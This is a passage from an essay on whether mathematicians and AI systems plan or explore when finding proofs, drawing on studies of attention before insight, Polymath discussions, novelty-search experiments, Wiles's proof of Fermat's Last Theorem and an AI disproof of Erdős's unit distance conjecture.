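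A researcher who didn't know what the team expected to find marked every time a mathematician in the films turned to a different inscription, such as an equation or a diagram, whether by writing, erasing, pointing, looking or speaking. There were 4,653 of these shifts, or one every three or four seconds, including those in pilot recordings that the main analysis left out. A second person marked each moment when a mathematician expressed an insight, for example by saying "aha" or "I see", and found 24 in the 12 sessions.

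The team then measured how surprising each shift was, given what the same person had done in the previous 60 seconds. If a shift has probability P, its surprisal in bits is

h = −log₂ P

Suppose the board has a line, a list and a triangle on it, and in the past minute a mathematician's attention has moved like this:

line, list, line, list, line, triangle, line, list, line

She has left the line four times, three times for the list and once for the triangle. If she now goes to the list again, that makes four shifts out of five, so P is 4/5 and the surprisal is 0.32 bits. If she goes to the triangle, P is 2/5 and the surprisal is 1.32 bits. If she turns to an equation she hasn't linked with the line in the past minute, P is 1/5 and the surprisal is 2.32 bits. The count includes the new shift, so even a connection she has never made before has a finite surprisal.

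Similarly, in one of the films, a mathematician had drawn a line to represent an interval of numbers, and she usually turned from it to a nearby list of numbers. About halfway through the session, she turned instead to a triangle on the far side of the board, a shift with a surprisal of 3.16 bits. She had an insight roughly thirty seconds later.

Averaged over all sessions, surprisal was 1.23 bits just before an insight, 1.25 just after and 1.07 at other times. It began to rise more than two minutes before the mathematician spoke, peaked shortly afterwards and then fell sharply. To test whether this was chance, the researchers shuffled the order of the shifts within each session 500 times. A rise before insights as large as the observed one was unlikely in the shuffled data (p = 0.03). But the rise was small. The probability of a typical shift fell from about 48% to about 43%, so one unusual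 shift means very little by itself.

According to the 2022 paper, the mathematicians also wrote less that was new in the minute before an insight. During that minute, 3.5% of their shifts were to a new inscription, compared with 7.4% at times away from an insight. They were mostly making new connections between things already on the board, much as Poincaré described ideas combining.

Scientific American's *Scientists See 'Eureka' Moments in Mathematicians' Chalkboard Writings* gives two possible explanations for the result and suggests it could be a mixture of both. An idea may already have been forming, and the mathematicians' eyes and hands followed it before they could put it into words. Or they may have been stuck and begun casting about for connections, one of which produced the idea. The article also quotes the physicist and mathematician Cristopher Moore, who would like to see the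 method combined with detailed interviews about what the mathematicians were thinking.

The first reading fits Byrnes's suggestion that a line of thought can seem promising before the thinker knows why. On the second reading, a mathematician may have deliberately decided to explore, but didn't choose each connection by predicting what it would lead to. The mathematician might even have got the idea from the board by accident, as people did from Maier's swinging cord. Lookahead is also possible, because someone working out a new approach several steps deep would also start looking at different parts of the board.

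Tabatabaeian and colleagues also built a small mathematical model to show how a gradual change can produce a sudden insight. Understanding, U, runs from 0 to 1. A drive to try new ideas, of strength γ, pushes U up, while attachment to the old idea pushes it down with a force of U(1 − U), which is never more than 1/4. While γ is small, U stays low. When γ passes about 0.26, the downward force can no longer balance the drive, and U rises sharply. Shortly before that, U becomes less steady, and so does the simulated mathematician's behaviour at the board. The researchers don't offer the model as a realistic account of thinking. But it produces both the sudden insight and the unsteadiness before it without any foresight, so neither is a sign of planning.

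The mathematicians were working on competition problems that they knew had proofs, and they had about 20 minutes to look for each proof. The measure also records when someone felt they had an insight, and that insight may have been wrong.

### Searches carried out in public

Research is much harder to film, and one alternative is to ask many mathematicians how they normally work, as Leone Burton did in interviews with 70 of them. *How Disciplinary Norms Influence Mathematicians' Views of Programming in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Olsen and Odden, 2026) reports that her interviewees described their research in terms of exploration, intuition, collaboration, conjecturing and invention, but presented mathematics in the classroom as a finished logical structure. These are still first-person accounts, but they concern ordinary work rather than one memorable day. They suggest that exploring is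 common and not limited to people like Atiyah and Thurston, though they can't show how much of it serves a plan.

Research that mathematicians have done together online is better recorded. In 2009 Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem by posting short comments, and he and Tao began the Polymath projects to find out. Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, counted seven projects by then, several of which had led to published papers. Gowers thought the roughly 800 comments from the first project might be the first complete record of how anyone had solved a serious research problem, including the dead ends.

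Some of these projects had a very definite goal. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) describes one that began after Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are less than some fixed distance apart. His proof gave a distance of 70 million, and reducing it to 2 would prove the twin prime conjecture. Other mathematicians started lowering the number almost at once, and the project brought their efforts together. They could judge an idea by whether it made the number smaller. A planner or a hill climber needs a score of this kind, but few research questions have one.

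Martin and Pease analysed a smaller discussion, Mini-Polymath 3, in which 27 people solved a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad in 74 minutes. The problem concerns some points in the plane, no three of them in a line. A straight line passes through one of the points and turns clockwise about it until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. The task is to show that some starting position of the line makes every point a pivot infinitely often.

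*Automating "human-like" example-use in mathematics* (Pease and Martin, 2018) reproduces part of the thread with timestamps. At 8:08 pm someone wrote that the problem is easy if the points are the corners of a convex polygon. A minute later Thomas H asked what happens if there is one point inside. At 8:17 Jerzy tried three corners of a triangle with a point in the centre, and thought the line would circle the corners forever without returning to the centre. He added that he must be missing something. At 8:21 Joe replied that the line does come back.

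Several participants had made a mistake that leads to this kind of false counterexample, picturing the line as a windmill's sail, which sticks out on only one side of the pivot. A full line that starts at the centre hits two corners, returns to the centre, hits two more corners, and so on. But if it starts at a corner and lies outside the triangle, it does go round the corners forever, so the start matters. The standard solution is to start with about half the other points on each side, because the number on each side then stays the same as the line turns. Jerzy's example contains a clue to this, since the good start has one corner on one side and two on the other, while the bad start has all the other points on one side.

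Martin and Pease put each of the 174 comments into one category according to its main activity.

| Main activity | Share | Approximate number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 33% | 57 | Asking for a case in which the line misses some points |
| Conjectures | 20% | 35 | Wondering whether any starting line will do |
| Proof | 14% | 24 | Suggesting induction by removing the outermost points |
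| Concepts | 10% | 17 | Defining the order in which the other points lie around a given one |
| Other | 23% | 40 | Clarifying, referring to earlier comments, being friendly |

The paper's introduction gives the figure for proof as 24%, probably by mistake, since 14% of 174 comments is about 24 comments. Either way, people spent more of the discussion on examples than on the proof, even though they had a precise statement to prove and knew it was true.

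The mathematicians may still have been planning. Pease and Martin note that 83% of the comments about examples concerned counterexamples or cases whose status wasn't yet clear, so most of them tested an idea, which can be part of a planned search. But the categories describe only what a comment was about, so they don't show whether its author chose it for where it would lead.

The same pattern appears in questions closer to research. In a sample of discussions on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians answer one another's questions, Martin and Pease found explicit examples in 34% of the responses and an acknowledged error in 37% of the discussions. But they rarely saw people invent new concepts there. People mostly bring questions they expect somebody can answer.

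### How far ahead they looked

Nobody has estimated how far ahead mathematicians plan, as van Opheusden and colleagues did for players of four in a row. The lookahead observed in these studies of mathematicians was usually shallow. Schoenfeld's mathematician saw that one technique would finish his problem, and Dr. G's first plan stopped working within a few lines.

A comment from Mini-Polymath 1, which Pease and Martin also analysed, goes further. The problem concerns a grasshopper that makes jumps of different lengths and must avoid certain points. One participant tried jumps of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which take the grasshopper from 0 to 10, with three "landmines" on the way, and pointed out that if the mines are at 3, 4 and 5, the grasshopper can land on 2, 6, 7 and 10. This is a plan of four jumps, but the jumps aren't steps in the proof. In the proof itself, the participant was working case by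 case, using induction or an earlier comment to deal with the easy cases, and found out along the way which case was hard.

This is close to Ngo's poet, who sees a little way ahead and relies on judgement for the rest. It also fits the more modest version of Yudkowsky's claim, because people who succeeded usually had some idea what a step was for. There is no evidence here of long chains of consequences worked out in advance, but these methods would have struggled to find any. A pen records only writing and speech, and a mathematician examining five possible continuations looks the same on camera as one staring at an equation. The Polymath rules also encouraged people to post each small idea at once, so looking six steps ahead before writing anything went against the spirit of the exercise. In Mini-Polymath 3, a long reply was also likely to arrive after the discussion had moved on.

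The choice of tasks biases the evidence in both directions. In the laboratory studies and the Mini-Polymath discussions, somebody else had supplied the goal, so nobody could wander about in a subject as Atiyah did, and mathematicians may look more goal-directed than they are. But a session of an hour or two is too short to show someone choosing a lemma because of a theorem they hope to prove next year. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) proposes following whole research projects, which could reveal both the wandering and the long-term planning. This would be difficult, because someone would have to record and classify everything a mathematician does each day, for months or years, without getting in the way.

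## Whether exploration is planning over a longer horizon

A mathematician who wants to prove a theorem may spend a year on an unrelated subject because it might supply a tool. This work can look aimless to an observer and still be part of a sensible plan. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore reply that even Atiyah was planning, but over decades. The reply is plausible because people with distant goals often should explore, but it is of little use unless there is some way to tell exploring for the sake of a goal from exploring without one.

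### When exploring pays

*Agent Spaces* (2021) defines exploitation as behaviour aimed at greater short-term reward, and exploration as behaviour aimed at improving the learner's understanding. The two often conflict because they compete for the same time. A planner can compare them by the value of information, which is how much the information is likely to improve a later decision. Information that couldn't change any decision has no value to a planner, however interesting it is.

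Suppose a mathematician has 24 months to prove a theorem, and each month of direct attack has a 1% chance of success. The chance that all 24 months fail is 0.99²⁴, so the direct attack succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%

The mathematician could instead spend the first 12 months exploring a neighbouring subject, with no chance of a proof that year but an even chance of finding a tool that raises the monthly chance to 6%. With the tool, the chance of a proof in the remaining 12 months is 1 − 0.94¹², or about 52%. Without it, the mathematician returns to the direct attack, and the chance is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. The overall chance of a proof is the average of the two, about 32%.

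Exploring raises the chance of proving the theorem if the chance of finding the tool, q, is more than about 25%. The overall probability of success with exploration is about 11.4% + q × 41%, compared with 21.4% without it. So someone who cares only about the theorem should sometimes spend half the available time exploring instead of working on it, and exploration alone isn't evidence against planning. They should explore less as time runs out. With only 15 months left and an even chance of finding the tool, spending 12 months exploring would reduce the chance of success from 14% to 10%.

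Researchers rarely know these numbers. Thurston could hardly have estimated his chance of reaching the geometrization conjecture before he had thought of it. *Large Discovery Models* (2026), which is about AI systems for science, describes a similar problem. A program can efficiently rank the candidates it is able to represent and still miss better ones that it can't represent. A mathematician may have only a rough sense that studying a subject tends to be fruitful.

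Exploration can also be useful without anyone estimating its value. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained an AI agent to play a machine with three arms that paid out at different, unknown rates. They rewarded it only for payouts, with no bonus for trying new things. On a scale where 0 is choosing at random and 1 is knowing the best arm from the start, the agent scored 0.70 when the payout rates stayed the same for 30 rounds on average. It scored close to 0 when the rates changed after every round, because nothing it learned was useful for long. Its score also fell to about 0 when its memory was too short.

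This suggests that a learner can come to explore purely because exploring earns it more reward. But the agent did about as well when the researchers trained it to count only the current round's reward, which gave it no reason to explore for the sake of later rounds. Its choices were nearly random at first and became steadier as it gained experience. In a harder task, crossing a grid with holes, counting later rounds did raise the score, from 0.41 to 0.67. So exploration isn't evidence of planning either, at least when the choices are simple.

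### Stepping stones that don't resemble the goal

The best case against treating exploration as a kind of planning comes from two computer scientists, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who argue in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that pursuing an ambitious goal can prevent someone from reaching it. They give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person has to push their fingers further in, which seems to make things worse.

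Lehman and Stanley call the discoveries that lead to a goal its stepping stones. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that people make these discoveries without foreseeing their later uses. A search that keeps whatever looks closest to the goal will discard stepping stones that don't resemble it. Lehman and Stanley's *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that measures of progress toward a goal are less informative the more ambitious the goal is.

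They tested this with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, using sensors that detected nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary program tried many networks, made altered copies of the ones that scored best, and repeated the process. One version scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. The other, called novelty search, ignored the goal and scored each robot by how far it finished from where other robots had finished:

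ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest of those other finishing points, and dist is the square of the distance. A robot whose nearest neighbours are all 1 unit away scores 1, and a robot whose nearest neighbours are all 5 units away scores 25, even if the second robot is further from the goal. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

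| Maze | Runs of each method | Solved by novelty search | Solved by scoring closeness to the goal | Solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | Not reported |

In the hard maze, a robot has to move well away from the goal before reaching it. Robots scored by closeness to the goal got stuck in dead ends near it and did no better than robots selected at random. Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed only about a third as many attempts as scoring by closeness. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) used still harder mazes and ran each method 100 times per maze. Novelty search solved one of them 85 times and another 48 times, while scoring by closeness never solved either.

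Lehman and Stanley also tried to evolve a two-legged robot that could walk. Rewarding distance favoured robots that fell a long way forward. Novelty search rewarded new ways of falling until the easy ones ran out, and after that a robot had to stay upright to do anything new. Over 50 runs, robots evolved by novelty search travelled an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for robots rewarded for distance.

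### Criticisms of novelty search

The maze with missing walls shows a serious weakness of searching only for novelty. Robots could wander into the empty space outside, where almost every finishing point was new but none helped. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) contrasts open-ended science with bounded tasks such as mathematics, but only set problems in mathematics are bounded. Research mathematics is open-ended, since anyone can go on writing new true statements forever, beginning with 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A mathematician who valued only novelty would learn very little, so something else must keep exploration near what matters.

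In the enclosed mazes, part of that guidance came from the researchers. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, point out that someone has to decide which differences in behaviour count as new, and must know which features of behaviour affect success, though not how they affect it. Comparing robots by where they finish relies on knowing that location matters in a maze. When Lehman and Stanley compared robots only by their distance from the goal, robots in different places could count as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A coarse measure of location still worked, though recording only which of 16 large squares a robot finished in made the search about three times slower. Kistemaker and Whiteson also complain that Lehman and Stanley never define stepping stones exactly.

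Keeping the goal but measuring progress differently may also work. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) divides a maze into regions and adds up a robot's reward separately in each, so a robot that does very well in one region can survive despite a poor total. With 16 or 64 regions, this did better than an established method that deliberately preserves variety.

Novelty helps little in some tasks. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, repeatedly try to improve solutions to problems such as planning a route through 60 cities. How often a model made small improvements predicted its final result, but how novel its proposals were did not. Novelty made an improvement more likely only when the search stayed near solutions that were already good. A shorter route is often a useful starting point for an even shorter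 one, whereas Lehman and Stanley had built their hard maze so that getting closer to the goal would mislead the search. They say it would be a mistake to conclude that novelty search is "better".

Where novelty search wins, it beats a program that scores robots by their distance from the goal. That program is a hill climber, not a planner, because it doesn't predict what lies beyond a wall. A planner with a map of the hard maze would move away from the goal when the route required it, just as someone solving x² + 6x = 7 will make the equation longer. The experiments are therefore evidence against choosing steps by how much they resemble the goal, but not against choosing them by where they lead.

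Lehman and Stanley could answer that researchers don't know which subjects will help. This is a good answer when nobody can even guess. But researchers who don't know can still plan to find out, and the calculation about the 24 months shows when this is worth the time. Novelty search doesn't make even that kind of plan and is still hill climbing, with novelty as the score. Lehman and Stanley note that it can't predict how to produce new behaviour, so it makes changes and keeps whatever turns out to be new.

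### Curiosity as a reward

A mathematician may also explore because finding things out is rewarding in itself. People who build learning machines sometimes give them a motive of this kind by adding a bonus:

total reward = reward from the task + β × novelty

where β sets how much novelty is worth compared with success. Other versions pay for surprise, so that the machine gains by visiting states it can't yet predict. A bonus is most useful when the task itself provides little guidance. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, use an old Atari game to represent problems where feedback is very infrequent or misleading. Mathematical research is often like this too, since years of work on a proof may bring no sign of whether it will succeed.

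A curious mathematician and a pure goal-seeker would often make the same choices, but they would differ when exploring makes the goal less likely to be reached. If the chance of finding the tool in the 24-month example were only 10%, a year of exploring would reduce the chance of proving the theorem from 21% to about 15%. The goal-seeker would not explore, but the curious mathematician might still think the year worthwhile.

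People can plan how to satisfy their curiosity. Someone may learn Russian, for example, to read a paper that looks interesting. But the goal of that plan is to find something out, which may have nothing to do with a distant theorem. Curiosity could also lead someone who never calculates the value of information to explore roughly as much as they should.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page by Yudkowsky and Soares on the website If Anyone Builds It, disputes the idea that a sufficiently smart AI would inevitably value novelty. Their view fits the 24-month calculation, in which a mathematician with no curiosity has good reason to explore. If they are right, evidence that mathematicians explore out of curiosity would show how people do research, but not that other minds must do it that way.

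Giving an AI system the freedom to explore does not ensure that it explores well. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a language-model agent that had to set its own goals. It kept giving itself the same tasks, and its behavior depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. The paper suggests training agents to explore productively, since the models of the time had learned to solve problems set by others.

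### Tests that could fail

After the fact, it is too easy to describe behaviour as planning. Suppose a mathematician spends a year on knots and then moves to number theory. Someone can call the year an investment if the knots later help with a theorem, or a reasonable gamble if they don't. Someone could even say the mathematician's goal was to study knots for exactly a year and then leave. Anyone counts as a perfect planner if their goal is defined by giving a score of 1 to exactly what they did and 0 to everything else.

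To avoid this, anyone who claims that a piece of exploration served a goal should name the goal first and then say what they expect to see. At least four tests could show them to be wrong:

1. Does the exploration change when the goal changes? Someone who studies knots in order to prove a theorem should soon reconsider if the theorem turns out to be false, or if a better route to it appears elsewhere.
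2. Does it stop when the goal is met? It shouldn't matter who meets it.
3. Does the person replace a blocked route with another route to the same end? Someone without that goal would be just as happy to follow the work wherever it led.
4. Can the person say beforehand what they would do differently depending on what they find? If no result would change a later decision, they aren't exploring for the value of information.

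Novelty search fails the first three tests. Moving the goal to another part of the maze wouldn't change what the program rewards. Lehman and Stanley programmed it to stop, but they say it could otherwise keep producing robots that finish in new places long after one has reached the goal.

The tests can also show that someone has named the wrong goal. The search for further proofs of Szemerédi's theorem fails the second test if the goal was to learn whether the theorem is true, but not if it was to get better estimates. It is fair to suggest a new goal after a failed test, but that goal must be tested too. "Understanding" is an acceptable goal if someone says, as Avigad recommends, what a person who understood the subject would be able to do; otherwise it can explain any choice of subject.

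Passing the tests shows that a goal influences what someone explores, but not how far ahead they can see.

### Eight years on Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles is a good case for the tests because his goal was public, old and exact. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Wiles found the problem in a library book when he was ten. In *Solving Fermat*, an interview for the American television series NOVA, he says he put it aside when he became a researcher because the available methods were 130 years old and he could have spent years getting nowhere. That decision was already based on where the work was likely to lead.

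Andrew Wiles studied elliptic curves, which are given by certain cubic equations, instead of Fermat's Last Theorem. He wasn't preparing to return to Fermat. As he says in NOVA's *The Proof* (1997), nobody then imagined that the two subjects were connected.

The connection came through a conjecture that grew out of the work of Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura in the 1950s. It states that every elliptic curve is modular, meaning roughly that it corresponds to one of a family of extremely symmetric functions called modular forms. In 1985 Gerhard Frey considered what would follow if Fermat were wrong. From a solution of uᵖ + vᵖ + wᵖ = 0, with p an odd prime and none of the numbers zero, he built the elliptic curve

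y² = x(x + uᵖ)(x − vᵖ)

which seemed too strange to be modular. Ken Ribet proved in the summer of 1986 that it couldn't be. To prove Fermat's theorem, it was now enough to prove the conjecture for a class of curves, called semistable, that would include Frey's. Other people had worked backward from Wiles's goal and reached his own subject.

When Wiles heard the news from a friend, he dropped all his other research. This clearly passes the first test, because he still wanted the same theorem but changed his work once he knew of a better route to it. He also considered what would happen if he failed. He told NOVA that partial results on the conjecture would be worthwhile mathematics even if he never reached Fermat.

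The introduction to his proof, Wiles (1995), *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, recounts the next eight years with dates. Wiles's main tool was a set of symmetries that each elliptic curve has for each prime number, and part of the problem was deciding which prime to use.

| Date | Difficulty | What he did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | Several months on the prime 2 had not given him a proof | Switched to 3, where a known theorem supplied a starting point |
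| Summer 1991 | Methods from Iwasawa theory, which he knew well, didn't seem strong enough for a formula he needed | Put them aside to extend a new construction by Matthias Flach |
| Early 1993 | His argument didn't cover some of the curves | Used the prime 5 to link them to curves he had already dealt with |
| Autumn 1993 | His extension of Flach's method had a gap | Tried to repair it, with Richard Taylor from January 1994 |
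| Spring 1994 | The repairs kept failing | Tried a new argument with Taylor, using the prime 2, and was stuck by the end of August |
| September 1994 | He still had no proof | Looked again at why Flach's method failed, and saw how to complete the approach he had dropped in 1991 |

Wiles passes the third test repeatedly, because every change of method served the same end, and he also passes the second. After the proof he told NOVA, "My mind is now at rest." Yet he had proved the conjecture only for semistable curves, and he thought his method was well suited to proving it for all curves. If his goal had been the conjecture itself, the remaining cases would have been an obvious next task. Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor later proved them.

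But Wiles's own description doesn't sound much like planning. He compares the work to exploring a dark mansion. He stumbles around a room, bumping into the furniture, and gradually learns where each piece is. After about six months he finds the light switch, sees where he was, and goes into the next dark room. On an ordinary day he did calculations to explain some small piece of mathematics and tried to fit it into a broader picture. Sometimes no earlier work helped and he had to find something completely new, and he calls it "a mystery where that comes from". In an autobiography for the Shaw Prize (2005), he recalls trying and retrying ideas until he could force them to take shape.

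He had a very distant goal but usually couldn't see far along the route. He believed he was on the right track, yet thought the methods he needed might not exist for another hundred years. He could use his goal to decide which approach to try and when to give up on it, but not to find the insight that would make it work.

Some of Wiles's most important ideas came from things whose use he hadn't foreseen. In May 1993 he was casually looking at a paper by Barry Mazur when a sentence about a nineteenth-century construction gave him the idea of using the prime 5. The final step in 1994, which made his older approach work, depended on a special kind of prime that he had first noticed in 1992 while working on Flach's method. He began using these primes in the older approach almost unconsciously, during a Princeton lecture explaining a different part of the proof, when he still had no intention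 of returning to that approach. These are stepping stones in Lehman and Stanley's sense, even though the project was single-minded. Wiles could use them because he still had the goal and recognized what would help him reach it.

The earlier work by others that Wiles built on supports Lehman and Stanley more strongly. Someone in 1955 who wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and judged subjects by how much they resembled Fermat's equation, would have had no reason to work on Taniyama's questions. Nobody planned all the work that led from those questions to the proof. Wiles could plan his part only after Frey and Ribet had connected Taniyama's questions to Fermat's theorem.

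Wiles wrote his account soon after finishing, and other people witnessed several of the events in it, including the 1993 lectures and the failed repairs. But he is an unusual case. Ribet told NOVA that he knew of nobody else who had worked for so long without telling people what they were doing. Wiles's case passes the tests, which shows that exploration can serve a goal for eight years, not that it usually does. Atiyah would be much harder to test for planning, because he named no theorem that anyone could watch him give up or replace. Someone would have had to ask him, each time he changed subject, what he expected to learn and what he would do if he was wrong.

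## How AI systems reach new theorems

Nobody asked Atiyah what he expected to learn each time he changed subject, but something like this is possible with an AI system, because a computer can save every word the system writes while it works on a theorem. Some AI systems plan explicitly, and others have no separate planning program. Systems without one now settle famous open problems, so hard mathematics doesn't require a separate planning program, though these systems may still plan in some less visible way.

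### Searching a tree and writing prose

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, fits the planning model exactly. A state is whatever the system still has to prove, and a step is a Lean command. Lean computes the state that each command produces, and the system succeeds when nothing is left to prove. A trained neural network suggests commands and estimates how promising each new state is. In the odd-numbers problem, one command would split the goal into the case n = 1 and the step from n to n + 1, while another might only rearrange the sum. AlphaProof can follow each option several commands further before choosing one. For hard contest problems, it also generated many variants of the problem and trained on them, which resembles Pólya's advice to look for a related problem.

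In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Liu describes programs of this type as pruning a search tree. They search a narrow space that someone fixed in advance, and a computer checks every candidate.

A language model that reasons in prose instead uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure does not include listing the available steps or comparing where they lead. Yet in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model of this kind solved five of the six Olympiad problems, a gold-medal score, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think achieved the same score.

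In 2021, Yudkowsky thought a mathematician built like GPT-3 would need an outer program like AlphaZero's to direct its search. AlphaProof follows that design, but the models that write proofs in prose got further without it. These models can still search within a single stream of text, by writing down an idea, following it for a page and giving it up. Their training also rewarded them for reaching correct answers, so they may have learned which ideas to follow.

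### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n. Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs. For example, shrinking the unit grid by a factor of √65 puts points that were √65 apart at distance 1. Each point away from the edge then has 16 neighbours at distance 1 instead of four, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4².

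| Square of the distance that shrinks to 1 | Neighbours of each point | Pairs, for n points in a very large grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2n |
| 5 | 8 | 4n |
| 65 = 5 × 13 | 16 | 8n |
| 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 | 16n |
| 32,045 = 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 | 32n |

Each new prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours. But the next such primes are 37 and 41, so every doubling needs a grid many times larger than the last, and the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed δ above zero, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. He offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

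OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1. Its proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that 0.014 works.

Erdős's grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi. In that number system, 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and the choice between these factors doubles the number of neighbours. Erdős used more and more primes in this system, while the AI proof keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems. With a suitable system, the same prime can split into as many pairs of factors as needed. Each pair gives another choice between two factors, so the number of neighbours keeps doubling without larger primes.

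Each number in such a system has a position in each of f planes. The construction takes all the numbers that lie within a fixed distance of some centre in every plane, then plots their positions in just one plane. It relies on differences that have length 1 in every plane, so two numbers that differ by one of these are plotted as points 1 apart. The number of points, n, and the number of these pairs both multiply as f grows. If, to use invented figures, there are at most 1,000^f points and at least 1,100^f pairs, then the number of pairs is at least n^(log 1,100 / log 1,000), or about n^1.0138.

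The larger systems could lose this advantage if unique factorization fails too badly in them or their numbers are spread too thinly. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found infinite sequences of systems in which both problems stay limited. Number theorists knew this work well, but its relevance to points in the plane surprised them.

### What the transcript shows

OpenAI said the model was a general-purpose one that hadn't been trained specifically for mathematics, "scaffolded to search through proof strategies" or aimed at this problem. OpenAI had given it a collection of Erdős's problems as a test. Alon and eight other mathematicians, who checked and simplified the proof, say the model produced the mathematics in one shot. People then used Codex to help improve the exposition. So no separate program compared possible routes to a proof and chose one for the model.

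OpenAI also published an abridged version of the chain of thought. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, found that most of the thoughts were attempts to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics. After it reached the crucial idea, in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", it worked toward the proof quite methodically. Earlier, it had written that the best arrangements can always use algebraic numbers, though perhaps of enormous degree, and that the degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

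This looks like a long stretch of exploring followed by work toward a definite target. Thurston's years of work on hyperbolic spaces followed the same order, though the model had its question from the start. The words "Suppose optimistically" suggest that the model also worked backward. It looked ahead a little too, since one line mentions possible "nuisances" with sequences of number systems whose degree repeatedly doubles, and the proof uses sequences whose degree triples. Alon and colleagues found that doubling is slightly simpler, so if the model chose tripling to avoid those nuisances, it misjudged the consequences.

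### Why people had not found it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had put this one on a list of the ten best only a month earlier. In his contribution to the remarks by Alon and colleagues, he gives four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet:

1. spend a lot of time on the conjecture;
2. seriously try to disprove it, even though Erdős always said he believed it;
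3. expect enough from other number systems to explore them at length;
4. know enough of the relevant number theory to see that existing results could supply the right systems.

As an invented example, if one suitable mathematician in ten met each condition independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. The real odds were probably worse, because people who knew the number theory seldom worked on the geometry. Another of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, thinks that a group with their combined expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, but nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group.

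Sawin explains why even a mathematician who tried other number systems could have missed the construction. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one new system and use more and more primes. Sawin calculates that this gives only Erdős's bound, whichever system one chooses. The bound improves only when the system grows while the primes stay fixed. Someone testing larger systems one at a time, with more and more primes in each, would therefore see no improvement and have no reason to continue. Judging each step by its immediate gain would not help them, just as it did not help the robots in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze.

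Jacob Tsimerman came closer, having briefly looked for a counterexample in families of number systems whose size stayed limited. He thought of letting the size grow, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. It involves many choices, such as how large the primes and the region should be, and it is hard to keep any intuition about all of them at once. He suggests that AI systems may have an edge because they can keep working on such problems without getting overwhelmed.

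Tsimerman was planning when he decided not to try this route. He predicted how much work it would take and how likely it was to succeed, and sensibly left it alone. In this case, good judgement about where steps lead kept people from finding the answer. The same odds can justify an attempt by a system that can more easily spare the time.

Gowers used the case to try out his measure of difficulty. He suggests three hints for an expert:

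1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalize it.
3. Use number systems of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded.

Sawin supplied the third hint and thought that an expert would probably need more help after it. Gowers still has the impression that the whole hint sequence is fairly short, even though the first hint would have surprised him, since he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distances would have needed many more hints. He misunderstood the news at first and spent an evening believing that the model had proved Erdős right. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky.

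Luck alone is a poor explanation, because within days Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. Gowers doesn't rely much on luck as an explanation either. He thinks AI could remain behind people on harder proofs only if it explores possible hints much less efficiently than they do. He saw no obvious sign of that in the chain of thought, but added that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each step.

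### What a chain of thought leaves out

The published transcript can't show how efficient the search was, because OpenAI shortened it and may have removed some of the dead ends. Even a complete transcript, like a record of a person thinking aloud, might leave out part of the reasoning, because each word in a chain of thought comes from a very large computation that the text need not describe.

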